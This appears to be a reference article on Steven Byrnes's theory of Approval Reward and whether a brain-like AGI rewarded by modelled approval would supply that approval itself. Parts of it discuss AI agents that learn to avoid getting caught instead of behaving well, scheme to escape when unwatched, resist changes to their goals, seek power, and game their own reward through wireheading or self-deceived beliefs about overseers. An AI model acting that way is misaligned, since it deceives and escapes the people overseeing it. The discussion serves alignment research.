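# Self-generated approval: whether an AGI rewarded by its own model of other minds would imagine the approval it seeks

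## What approval reward is and why an agent might supply its own

Approval Reward is a proposed part of human motivation in which people feel pleasure when they think someone who matters to them feels good about them, and displeasure when they think that person feels bad about them. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Astera, coined the term. He has spent several years asking whether programmers should put a similar drive into an AGI so that it would care what people think of it. One difficulty is that the pleasure seems to come from the thought of approval, and a mind can produce that thought when nobody has approved of anything.

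Byrnes noticed that he supplies his own approval when he rereads his blog posts. When someone important to him compliments a new post, he feels a strong urge to reread it straight away, even though he considers rereading his own writing a waste of time. He thinks this is because he imagines the admirer reading each paragraph and liking it, and the imagined reaction feels good, although the real compliment happened only once. It took him a long time to work this out because the other person stays at the back of his mind while he reads.

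A blogger who imagines readers' approval loses a few minutes. The same habit could matter much more in an AGI, because its designers would be relying on its desire for approval to keep it treating people decently.

### Reward, value and the world model

The AGI in this report is a *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that learns and plans by the same broad methods as the human brain, with a reward function that its programmers write. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, expects it to use a not-yet-invented variation on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards.

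The *reward function* is the part of such an agent that outputs a number for how good or bad the present moment is. In people, according to Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), pain lowers the number and eating when hungry raises it. In an AGI, the reward function would be a slot in the source code that programmers could fill however they liked. Byrnes considers the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene.

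The agent also has a *world model*, its learned model of how things are and what will happen, including what goes on in other people's minds, and a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is. The agent learns these estimates from past rewards, so reward and value mostly agree, but they can differ. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Taking the drug would bring a large reward, but many people refuse to try it because they do not want to become addicts. Their value function gives the plan a low estimate, and they act on that estimate. Some people even change the reward to match, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

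*Wireheading* means getting reward by acting on the reward process itself instead of doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. The clearest case would be an AGI that rewrote its reward function to return the largest possible number. Daydreaming about applause is a less clear case, since the agent leaves the code unchanged and only gives the reward function a pleasing thought as input.

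### Why anyone would want it in an AGI

Many researchers who think it will be hard to give a powerful AGI good motives expect it to be a ruthless optimizer, one that cares about how the world ends up and does whatever gets it there. Such an agent has reason to gather power and to stop anyone from changing its goals, because both help with almost any aim. People also pursue long-term goals, but most don't behave this way. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, shares this expectation about AGI and attributes the difference in humans largely to Approval Reward.

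Take someone who saves money for three months to buy a car. The usual story is that they put up with discomfort now for a benefit later. Byrnes thinks that the saver is mostly enjoying it now. They feel proud of the plan, and they tell their friends how it is going, or at least imagine telling them. Pride of this kind works when nobody is around. It attaches to following social norms as well, and to punishing people who break them, and Byrnes argues that a society can keep nearly all of its police, judges and tax officials honest only because nearly everyone feels it. (His figure of 99% is a round number, not a measurement.)

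Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also explains deference. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, once remarked that normal people who found their help unwelcome would look for a different way to help. Byrnes agrees, and thinks this seems normal because of Approval Reward. An agent that cared only about the outcome would not have this reason to change course.

The drive also shapes which desires people want to have. Someone can crave candy and wish they didn't. This makes little sense for a ruthless optimizer. If it wants to cure cancer, it will also want to keep wanting that, because the desire makes a cure more likely. People seem to work differently. Byrnes claims that the desires a person endorses are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds. An AGI built along the same lines might accept changes to its goals if the people it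 admired would think well of an agent that did.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives a further reason to include Approval Reward, which is to balance a companion drive called Sympathy Reward. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure an agent gets from thinking that a friend feels good, whether or not the friend is thinking about the agent. Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward alone would give a powerful AGI one overriding aim, to produce as much pleasure as possible, and that the AGI might pursue it by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He wants to add Approval Reward because it brings respect for what people actually prefer.

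The examples are everyday observations that Byrnes interprets through a theory, and other theories of pride and conformity could also explain them. The brain circuit he proposes as the source of the drive is a hypothesis, and his *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) says that the hypothesis needs experimental data.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI, which would get its motives from a reward function, will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers write it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already show some of the behavior that goes with Approval Reward. Byrnes attributes this to their having learned by imitating people. He does not expect such models to develop into AGI. Many others in the field disagree, but his argument about brain-like AGI does not depend on who is right.

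### Outward events and inner thoughts

As an apparent shortcut, programmers could reward the machine whenever it follows the rules and hope it comes to take pride in doing so. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button each time a robot behaves well. He expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following the rules, rather than wanting to follow them, which would leave it many opportunities for deceit.

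The button's owner can respond only to what they can see. Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on outward actions, behavior or the state of the world, which he says describes almost every reward function in the research literature. A game-playing program is rewarded for its score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, a second model that has learned from examples of good and bad answers scores the chatbot's text. Neither reward function has access to the agent's reasons. A punishment for lying is therefore also a punishment for getting caught lying, and since no overseer catches every lie, Byrnes thinks a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught.

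Byrnes gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times and punished harshly. Then a riot leaves the guards dead, the front door open and a bus waiting outside to take the inmates abroad. Nobody would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell until the police arrive, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail. The argument concerns agents that do not exist yet, and Byrnes grants that ordinary chatbot training has not produced machines that want to escape. He thinks this is because the reinforcement learning involved is weak and most of a chatbot's ability comes from imitation.

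A *non-behaviorist* reward function responds to what the agent is thinking. AI researchers have built a few, such as curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for encountering novelty. Byrnes believes that human social drives are also non-behaviorist. Suppose an important person made a confusing remark an hour ago, and the listener only now realizes it was a compliment. The listener feels pleasure at once, although nothing new has happened in the outside world.

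*Reward Function Design* uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work like this. Genes can build a brain that reacts badly to the sight of a big spider, but they can't build in a detector for one that is nearby and out of view. If the brain penalized only the sight of the spider, a person could avoid the penalty by shutting their eyes, and would learn to do so. A brain that also penalizes the *belief* that a spider is near avoids this problem.

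The drawback of this arrangement is that the agent can earn reward by daydreaming. When an agent with Approval Reward pictures an admired person smiling at it, the picture itself triggers some reward. A game-playing agent with a behaviorist reward can picture a win in great detail and receive nothing, and if its value function had rated the daydream highly, learning will lower that estimate. An agent can therefore earn reward by thought alone only if its reward function is non-behaviorist. In humans this reward is small, a faint echo, as Byrnes puts it, of what real praise from someone in the room would bring, but it is immediate and takes almost no effort. He would not be surprised if some people turned their attention to imagined approval 10,000 times a day, though nobody has measured this.

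The reward for imagined approval is a problem, but it is also what makes the drive attractive. On this theory, someone who keeps a promise that nobody will ever check is acting for an imagined witness. If the reward required a real witness every time, the reward function would be behaviorist again, and the agent would again learn to avoid getting caught.

### The argument for self-generated approval

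*Self-generated approval* is Approval Reward that the agent's own imagining or altered beliefs set off, with no matching approval from a real person. The basic argument that an agent could produce it has three steps:

1. Approval Reward depends on a modelled approver, that is, on what the agent's world model contains about another person's opinion of it.
2. The agent influences that model. It can choose whom to think about and what to imagine them seeing, and by deciding where to look for evidence it affects what it comes to believe about them.
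3. So the agent can raise its reward without pleasing anyone.

Step 1 is close to being true by definition. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Byrnes points out that Alex is moved by his belief about Hugh's views rather than by the views themselves, and that belief could be quite wrong.

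Step 2 is true of people, within limits. People can easily imagine a friendly face, but few can decide to believe that a hostile colleague adores them. An AGI's limits might be looser or tighter than ours, depending on its design.

The conclusion is only that the agent *can* do this. To show that it would do so habitually, we need another premise, that agents which learn from reward tend to repeat whatever brought it. This premise fairly describes reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would form the habit. A planning agent acts on its value function, which can rate a plan as bad even when the plan is expected to bring a lot of reward, as it does for the people who turn down the addictive drug.

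Self-generated approval can also be good. Alex might refuse to trick Hugh into thinking him honest because he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, and most people would be glad that he did. The worry is that an agent might reward itself with imagined approval for things the real person would not approve of, or imagine approval instead of doing anything worth approving.

An agent could supply its own approval in three ways. It could imagine approval, much as some writers of fan fiction put themselves into the story and have the hero compliment them. It could seek the good opinion of a person or character who is easy to please. It could also shift its beliefs about real people until it thinks they approve when they do not. Even an agent that does none of these may, while searching for plans that its modelled approver likes, find one that scores well only because the model is wrong about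 the real person.

This argument is spread across posts that Byrnes published between 2024 and 2026, the comments on them, and older work on wireheading by Daniel Dewey, Abram Demski, Tom Everitt and others, who asked what stops an agent from tampering with its own measure of success. Under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, one commenter worried that the inner source of approval might be "possible to game", and suggested that humans are safe from this mainly because they cannot edit their own minds. Another replied from experience that people can game it by changing whose approval they seek. Under the post about Alex and Hugh, a third asked what would correct imagined approval once it had drifted from what is good.

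Byrnes told the first commenter that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, but no proof that it can't.

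## How a thought about another person's opinion produces reward

A belief about somebody's opinion can trigger a reward only if the part of the brain that issues rewards can react to the belief. Byrnes thinks that part is too simple to understand what an opinion is. He divides the brain in two. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts out random and learns all its contents, including the person's whole world model, within a lifetime. The *Steering Subsystem*, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules that the genes set. It holds the innate drives, such as hunger and the aversion to pain, and acts as the reward function.

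### The grounding problem

Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. Your cortex represents this news with learned concepts, none of which has a label that your genes could have specified in advance. Byrnes compares the cortex to an enormous table with entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A particular combination of entries must somehow produce a small thrill. If Jun had named Fang instead, the news would have consisted of much the same kinds of data, but you might not have cared.

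*Grounding* means linking a learned, unlabelled concept to something the reward function can recognize. In 2024, Byrnes proposed a way the brain could do this, and has revised it several times since, most recently in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The proposal combines crude innate detectors, learned predictors and some innate control over attention.

### From a face to a feeling

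Genes can build simple detectors, such as a brainstem circuit that reacts to small scuttling shapes and so fires at most spiders, and at centipedes too. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals have similar detectors for their own species, since nearly all of them mate, fight and raise young, and treat their own kind differently from everything else. In humans the triggers would include faces, voices and a human way of walking. When a detector fires, it sets off what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, which makes your attention jump to whoever is there.

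The reflex carries no information about how that person feels. Byrnes's explanation relies on *thought assessors* for that. These are learned predictors that take the current thought in the cortex as input and send the Steering Subsystem a prediction of one innate signal, such as bodily arousal. (He also calls the kind used here "short-term predictors".) An assessor then receives the real signal and adjusts to reduce its error. After a few frights, it predicts arousal from the sight of a spider, the word "spider" or the corner of the basement where the last one was.

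The assessor that matters most for social feelings takes as input the concepts your cortex uses for your own bodily and emotional states. It learns which of these unlabelled concepts stands for pleasure by comparing them with the pleasure you feel. Byrnes likens it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find where the network represents some idea.

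When you read a novel whose hero is furious, your concept of rage is active but you may be calm. If the assessor kept learning while you read, it would come to treat the concept of rage as a poor predictor of real rage. Byrnes therefore proposes that its learning rate drops to zero whenever you are not attending to your own feelings. It still gives an output at those times but does not update.

Suppose your boss, Zoe, walks in smiling. The social attention reflex turns your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. Your feeling-concepts no longer have to match how you feel, so they settle on whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. You know from your own life that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile activates your concept of pleasure. The assessor learned from your own pleasure, and it responds to the concept as it would if you were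 the one pleased. Byrnes adds a gate that opens only while the reflex is active. A pleasure signal that passes through the gate must be about someone else, so the Steering Subsystem can treat it as a sign that Zoe is pleased.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he thinks even that name may overstate what happens. Your idea of Zoe has only activated your idea of pleasure. You need not share her pleasure or take her point of view.

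The mechanism can pass on only feelings for which the Steering Subsystem already has a signal. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, you can work out what she sees, but no innate circuit responds to saxophones. The same limit applies to opinions. Alex, who admires Hugh and takes pride in honesty because Hugh does, may have a detailed idea of Hugh's moral views, but those views can affect Alex's reward only through the pleasure or disgust he expects Hugh to feel.

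### From a feeling to a reward

When Zoe seems pleased or displeased, Byrnes's *compassion/spite circuit* produces a reward whose sign depends on an innate friend-or-enemy setting. If you see her as a friend, her pleasure produces positive reward and her displeasure produces negative reward. If you see her as an enemy, the signs are reversed, so you enjoy her displeasure.

The friend-or-enemy setting depends on other social instincts, which Byrnes has mostly not worked out. He suggests that it moves towards "friend" for someone you repeatedly associate with good things, such as being fed when you are hungry. He pictures two groups of neurons that suppress each other, so a person can be more or less of a friend but hardly both friend and enemy at once.

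The second multiplier is *physiological arousal*, the brief jump in alertness when you notice someone. Byrnes treats it as a measure of how much seems to be at stake. You may feel equally warm towards your boss and your neighbor, but you will probably react more strongly to your boss's mood. Arousal also determines whose admiration people want most. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says that how much you crave someone's admiration depends on how important the interaction feels, and not, as he used to think, on how much you admire them. For example, his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but was almost indifferent to that of a four-year-old who idolized him.

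Byrnes uses the same multiplier to explain sociopathy. If sociopaths have unusually low arousal, everything the circuit produces should be weak in them, while drives that arousal does not multiply, such as hunger, should be normal. He likes this simple theory but has not tested it.

### What makes it approval

So far the circuit explains why you would want Zoe to be happy, which is Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward requires her to be pleased *with you*. Byrnes thinks the brain needs no further mechanism to detect this, because of when the circuit fires.

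When Zoe walks over and says "hey", or looks up and meets your eye, she strongly triggers your social attention reflex, and she is also very likely to be thinking about you. So her feelings tend to be about you when your brain is most sensitive to them. Byrnes thinks the brainstem has a detector for eye contact, and perhaps a more general one for being the target of another creature's attention. Even a mouse needs to know when a fox has turned towards it, so it can stop hiding and run.

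You learn to want whatever reliably precedes reward. If this circuit rewards you mostly when people are paying attention to you, you will come to want their good opinion, whereas if it rewards you mostly when you watch people who haven't noticed you, you will come to want their happiness. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people care much more about being liked than about others' welfare, or the other way round, even though the same circuit drives both.

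In *Social drives 1* (2025) he sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **You see them as a friend** | *Approval Reward*: you want them to like you and be impressed | *Sympathy Reward*: you want them to be happy |
| **You see them as an enemy** | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you want them to suffer |

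The genes specify only the circuit, and Approval Reward is a convenient label for what it does in one common kind of situation. This matters for self-generated approval because it means that nothing in the proposed circuit checks whether Zoe is really thinking about you. The circumstances in which people usually meet connect her feelings to you.

### A schematic formula

Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams and gives no equation. As this reference's own summary, Approval Reward at a given moment is roughly:

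reward = friend setting × arousal × the feeling about you that you attribute to the other person

The friend setting and the attributed feeling can each be positive or negative, and arousal is zero or more. If you feel equally friendly towards two people but one of them causes four times as much arousal, the same compliment from that person produces four times the reward. With an enemy, the friend setting is negative, so multiplying it by their annoyance with you, which is also negative, gives a positive reward, called Provocation Reward.

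The formula simplifies even Byrnes's sketch. He expects a qualitative change when someone goes from friend to enemy, and he thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, when a person feels overwhelmed. The formula also leaves out the gate, which blocks all reward unless the social attention reflex fires.

None of the factors is a fact about the other person. Each is a state of your own brain, and your own thinking can move it:

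- **The attributed feeling** moves most easily, at least in imagination. Beliefs are harder to shift, because what you have seen and remember limits them.
- **Arousal** changes with the person you think about and how important you take them to be. Looking away helps too. Byrnes suggests that embarrassed people cover their faces because eye contact raises arousal and makes the other person's disapproval hurt more.
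- **The friend setting** is slower to change, but it can depend on what you dwell on. Byrnes doubts that anyone is friend and enemy at the same instant. He thinks some people feel like friends when you think about one side of them and like enemies when you think about another, and that you can switch quickly between the two.
- **The gate** stays shut if you don't think of the other person, or don't think of them as a person.

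In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes lists ways disapproval might fail to hurt. You could ignore the critic, stop seeing them as a person, decide they are an enemy or a nobody, or persuade yourself that they approve after all. Since disapproval is unpleasant, you have a motive to do all of these. You cannot change the multiplication, because it is part of the Steering Subsystem.

### Why imagined people count

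Approval Reward also works when Zoe is absent and you are only thinking about her. Byrnes attributes this to a thought assessor that learns to predict the social attention reflex. Over years of real encounters, it learns which thoughts go with having a person in front of you. Its prediction can then trigger the reflex, which Byrnes describes as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. When a thought of Zoe is vivid enough to trigger the reflex, your feeling-concepts come to represent how she would feel about you, and the circuit produces reward.

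He calls this *generalization upstream of the reward signals*. Thoughts lead to reward, and reward leads to learning. Thought assessors come before the reward, so when an assessor responds to an imagined smile somewhat as it would to a real one, the result is real reward. The value function comes after the reward, and although it can also generalize from real smiles to imagined ones, its mistakes don't last.

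A simple learning rule shows the difference. Let V be the agent's estimate of how rewarding it is to daydream about praise, r the reward the daydream actually brings, and η the learning rate, a small positive number. After each daydream the agent updates its estimate:

V ← V + η(r − V)

Say that real praise is worth 1, and that because daydreams resemble it, the agent starts with V = 0.5. If only the value function generalizes, the daydream itself brings r = 0. V falls towards zero and the agent loses interest. If the thought assessors generalize too, the daydream might bring r = 0.05. V still falls, but it stops at 0.05 and stays there for as long as the reward keeps coming. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

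The upstream step also keeps you afraid of a spider after you close your eyes, and in the social case it lets you care about a friend who is suffering in another city.

The arrangement works only if the assessors do not learn too much from imaginary scenes. Suppose the pleasure assessor went on learning while you pictured Zoe's delight. Your concept of pleasure would be active while you felt very little pleasure yourself, so the link between the concept and the assessor's output would gradually weaken. Eventually you would get no reward for imagining approval or for noticing real approval, because both rewards depend on that link. Byrnes's answer, as with the novel, is that the learning rate is zero whenever your attention is not on your own feelings. The circuit needs this rule to read other people's feelings at all, and the rule also preserves the reward for imagining them.

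Byrnes's account of how assessors learn suggests why imagined approval brings only a faint reward. An assessor adds up many weak clues. If a spider once jumped out at you from an exercise bike in a dim basement, the assessor would attach a little alarm to that bike, to exercise bikes in general, to the basement and to the dim light. A different bike in a bright gym shares only one of these clues, so it would produce almost no alarm. An imagined Zoe likewise shares only some clues with the real one, and she cannot trigger the brainstem's direct reactions to a face or eye contact, which raise your arousal. Nobody has measured the difference in strength between the rewards from real and imagined approval, and it might not be the same in an AGI.

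### Models with a simulated judge

Cognitive scientists reached a related idea without neuroscience. To explain why people will waste money to avoid seeming to play favorites, *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments* (Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of someone who divides rewards between other people and imagines how an observer will judge the division.

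The model starts with a simple decision maker, whose expected utility for an action *a* is:

EU_base(a) = Σᵢ αᵢ E[rᵢ] − α_IA E[I]

Here rᵢ is what person *i* receives and αᵢ is how much the decision maker cares about that person. The term I measures how far the shares depart from what each person deserves, and α_IA is how much the decision maker dislikes such departures. The decision maker usually picks the action with the highest utility but sometimes picks another.

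A simulated Judge then sees the action and works backwards. Starting from even odds that the decision maker favors someone, the Judge uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate P(partial | a), the probability of favoritism given that action. The full model runs this Judge in the decision maker's head before the choice and subtracts a penalty:

EU_constructed(a) = EU_base(a) − α_PA P(partial | a)

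The weight α_PA measures how much the decision maker dislikes appearing partial. The penalty, like Approval Reward, depends on what the agent predicts someone will think, so it can apply even if no real observer says anything.

The team tested the model with an imaginary office in which Max has to set bonuses for two employees. He can give $1,000 to one and $100 to the other, or give both the same amount, which varied from nothing to $1,100. One group of 89 people chose for him. Another 104 people learned what he had chosen and judged which employee he liked better.

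When the two employees had equally good evaluations, nearly half of the choosers gave both nothing rather than pay unequal bonuses. When the equal option was $100 each, more than three-quarters took it, although the unequal split would have given one employee $900 more and the other no less. The judges saw the unequal split as strong evidence of favoritism. A second experiment let Max flip a coin for the larger bonus. The judges did not hold the coin flip against him, and when the equal bonus was $100 or less, people now flipped the coin instead of wasting the money.

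A dislike of inequality alone can't easily explain this, since the coin flip ends in the same unequal split. The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in average choices across the conditions, compared with 82% for the model without the penalty for looking partial. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted each model to half of the data and tested it on the other half, the figures were 96% and 74%. This is good evidence that people care about looking fair, at least in hypothetical choices they make online. We can learn little about the brain from these results, because the experiments did not measure reward signals and many mechanisms could produce the same choices.

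An agent built on these equations would gain nothing by daydreaming. It compares actions, and the Judge applies a fixed rule to each one, so the agent can get a better verdict only by acting differently. Each verdict also counts once, however often the agent thinks about it. Byrnes's circuit, by contrast, rewards whatever you are thinking now, and does so again when you return to the thought. Caring about an imagined judgment therefore leads to self-generated approval only if the agent is also rewarded for the thought and has some freedom over what the imagined judge sees or says.

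The two accounts also differ about how an agent behaves in private. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect an agent that only manages its image to stop behaving fairly when it suspects that nobody can see, though they allow that people may also be trying to look good in their own eyes. Byrnes expects some restraint to remain, at least for a while, because an unobserved misdeed still resembles earlier ones that somebody noticed. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and feeling nervous even though you are certain it can't get out.

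Another model from some of the same researchers describes how people attribute feelings to others. Byrnes's circuit needs these attributions as its input. *A Generative Model of People's Intuitive Theory of Emotions* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) models how observers predict the emotions of players in a public, high-stakes prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The observers attribute motives to the players that include concern for reputation. People therefore seem to have a fairly detailed theory of what others feel, which includes the wish to look good.

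### Evidence for the circuit

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the basic idea of learned predictors rock-solid, and he feels "pretty good" about attention and empathetic simulation. He is least confident about the compassion/spite circuit, which Approval Reward depends on, and describes it as much newer, more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

Some parts of Byrnes's proposal resemble things neuroscientists have found in the brain. He modelled the friend-or-enemy setting on two neighboring groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one active when an animal is hungry and the other when it is full, which suppress each other. For arousal he points to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in humans, whose activity can rise and fall within half a second, which would be fast enough to follow a glance. These findings show that brains contain parts of the right general kind,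 but not that the brain connects them as he proposes.

The animal evidence is also indirect. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. One would expect this if a friend-or-enemy setting controls compassion. But Byrnes points out that the rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding without simulating its feelings. He found no evidence either way on whether rats will go out of their way to spite a rat they dislike.

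Nobody has identified the key groups of cells. Byrnes guesses that the social attention reflex is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, because many cell groups there take part in social behavior. He places the friend-or-enemy neurons somewhere in the hypothalamus too, but says under *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, they are "not yet known to science". He names several possible regions for the assessor that reads feelings and says he doesn't know which is right. He also grants that two, three or seven circuits could have evolved for the behavior he attributes to one.

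The theory is still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier account of why people want to be liked, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. Such changes are normal for a young theory, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on its details. Byrnes attributes part of the uncertainty to a lack of research. In the concluding chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards and practically none directly about what the brain's reward function contains.

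He suggests looking for the reflex by tracing the connections from the brainstem's face detector and testing the cell groups they reach one by one. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and he thinks one is possible within years. Once the cells are found, researchers could also test whether the assessors really stop learning while attention is elsewhere. If they don't, the circuit cannot explain why imagined approval keeps its appeal.

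## Earning reward by imagining approval

If the circuit Byrnes proposes exists, imagining approval is the easiest way to get Approval Reward when nobody has approved of anything. Impressing a friend takes work, and she then has to find out about it, but imagining that she has found out takes a fraction of a second.

### Pride

Byrnes thinks almost everybody does this all day long, and calls it "an intense, almost-species-wide, nonstop addiction". Briefly thinking about how you might look from the outside is enough, he says, to produce a small reward. His figure of 10,000 times a day is a guess at what we would find if we could look inside someone's brain, especially someone preoccupied with how things come across. That is about once every six seconds over sixteen waking hours. Byrnes thinks these moments are often too subtle for people to notice, so asking people wouldn't help much to check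 the claim, and it is hard to refute.

He says the pleasure of these small rewards is what we sometimes call pride. Suppose your friends like baggy jeans. You put on a pair and feel a bit proud, because at the back of your mind you imagine your friends looking at you and approving. Then you mock a stranger in skinny jeans and feel proud again, because your friends would enjoy that too. You will probably tell them about it later and get their real approval.

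Byrnes also uses these glances to explain why people endorse the desires that their friends would admire. You usually picture yourself as someone else would see you, so it feels good to picture yourself with a desire your friends admire. If they love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, you will see your evening walk as something you truly want and your book as a bad habit, and you will use your willpower to take the walk.

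Some pride may have other sources. Byrnes allows that thoughts about yourself can feel good for reasons unrelated to other people. Someone who finishes a crossword alone may just enjoy having finished it.

### Credit for real and imaginary deeds

Suppose Ana finds a wallet, returns it, and then imagines how pleased her sister would be. Ben has never found a wallet, but he imagines returning one and pleasing his sister. Both imagine a pleased sister, so both should get some reward. Ana's pride is useful because it makes her more likely to return the next wallet, while Ben learns only that daydreaming is pleasant.

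We can tell the two cases apart by asking how the real sister would feel if she knew everything, including what the daydreamer was doing at that moment. Ana's sister would be pleased, but Ben's would have no reason to be, and she would be angry if he had kept someone's wallet last week. The proposed circuit can't make this check because its only input is the thought.

By this test, Byrnes's habit of rereading his blog posts is a mixed case. His admirer really did like the post, but might be less impressed to learn he was reading it for the fourth time. People can keep imagining credit for something they really did long after it has stopped helping anyone.

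Plans are harder to judge because a person can't tell at the time whether he will follow through. The person saving for a car enjoys feeling proud months before he has one. If he buys the car, the pride helped him get there, but if he gives up after a week, he has enjoyed a week of pride for doing very little.

Imagined approval can also be useful when it is wrong. Byrnes has a gut feeling that his readers get as excited as he does about every small detail of his technical posts. He thinks this is probably false, but it makes him want to get the details right, and he says it is practically a requirement of his job.

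Psychologists have suggested similar ways to tell useful fantasies from empty ones. *Functional fantasies*, a 2023 study of grandiose daydreams in people with narcissistic traits, suggests asking whether the fantasy has a basis in the person's past experience and whether the person has done anything to make it come true. The study could not test either idea directly.

### What people learn from imagined encounters

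An agent that rewards itself by imagining approval might waste time daydreaming. It could also come to value whatever appears in its daydreams, because agents come to want whatever reliably precedes reward. Two experiments on people suggest that something like this happens.

In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked 18 people to name places and people from their own lives and rate how much they liked each one. The researchers chose places a participant felt neutral about and paired each with someone the participant either liked very much or disliked. Participants repeatedly imagined meeting that person at that place while in a brain scanner, then rated all the places and people again.

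Participants now liked all the places better, but the gain was larger for places where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The liked people were also more familiar than the disliked ones, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore matched the two groups of people for familiarity in a repeat study with 30 participants. They registered their plan in advance and found the effect again (d = 0.69).

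The other, newer experiment concerns people's feelings about each other. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), 49 people chose between pairs of acquaintances they felt neutral about. After each choice, the participant read a short description of a scene with the chosen person, such as the acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday or returning their bike broken. They had eight seconds to imagine the scene, then rated how pleasant it had been. Some acquaintances appeared in pleasant scenes 80% of the time and others only 30%. Each participant completed 96 rounds.

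The task was to pick whoever was likelier to bring a pleasant scene, so it is not very surprising that participants learned to choose the acquaintances with the nicer scenes (r = 0.87, a large effect). But they also liked these people more when they rated their acquaintances again afterwards (r = 0.49, after subtracting the change for acquaintances who had not appeared in the task). Their liking for the people with the less pleasant scenes did not change.

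The researchers compared five mathematical models of the choices. The model that fitted best for 32 of the 49 participants uses the same learning rule as the earlier daydreaming example, V ← V + η(r − V), but r is now based on how pleasant the participant found the scene. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds when a reward is better or worse than expected, followed the model's value for r − V (d = 0.81). So the brain seems to learn from imagined pleasures much as it learns from real ones.

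Participants in these experiments did not imagine praise, although a birthday greeting is fairly close to it. A computer also picked the scenes for them, so a scene could be more pleasant than they expected. Someone who daydreams at will already knows what will happen in the scene, so it holds no surprise. According to the learning rule, nothing new is learned without surprise, so the preference would stop growing, but it would not fall as long as the scenes stayed pleasant.

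Dabas and colleagues suggest that learning without feedback from the world may help to sustain anxiety and depression in people who repeatedly imagine bad outcomes. An AGI that repeatedly imagined one engineer praising it might similarly come to prefer that engineer, even if she had never praised it.

### Fantasy and effort

Imagining success might also reduce the effort people put into achieving it. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) tested this in four experiments in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*. In the one that involved imagined approval, they asked 164 female students to picture themselves wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. About half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the rest were asked to question whether everyone did.

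The experimenters measured systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when the body prepares for effort. After adjusting for each student's starting level, they found that it fell by 1.7 mmHg in the students who imagined admiration and rose by 0.2 mmHg in those who questioned it. The type of fantasy accounted for 2.4% of the variation between students. Kappes and Oettingen call the effect rather small and note that the students had no immediate chance to wear such shoes. The comparison was also imperfect, because the doubting students had to switch from pleasant thoughts to unpleasant ones, which may take more effort.

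The other experiments dealt with these problems in different ways:

- Fifty students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic than those who imagined things going badly, with average ratings of 2.18 and 2.75 out of 5. The type of fantasy explained 8% of the variation.
- Forty students completed a study in which they imagined either a wonderful week ahead or simply the week ahead. Those who imagined a wonderful week felt less energetic straight afterwards (2.27 against 3.00, or 16% of the variation). A week later they also reported managing their week less well (5.74 against 6.57 on a seven-point scale, or 10%).
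- Eighty students imagined either getting a good grade or having a drink, after the experimenters had made half of them thirsty. Fantasies lowered energy more when they were about whatever the students needed more at the time.

These results point the same way, but they are not strong. The second and third experiments had small samples, two of the differences barely reached statistical significance, and the students judged their own weeks.

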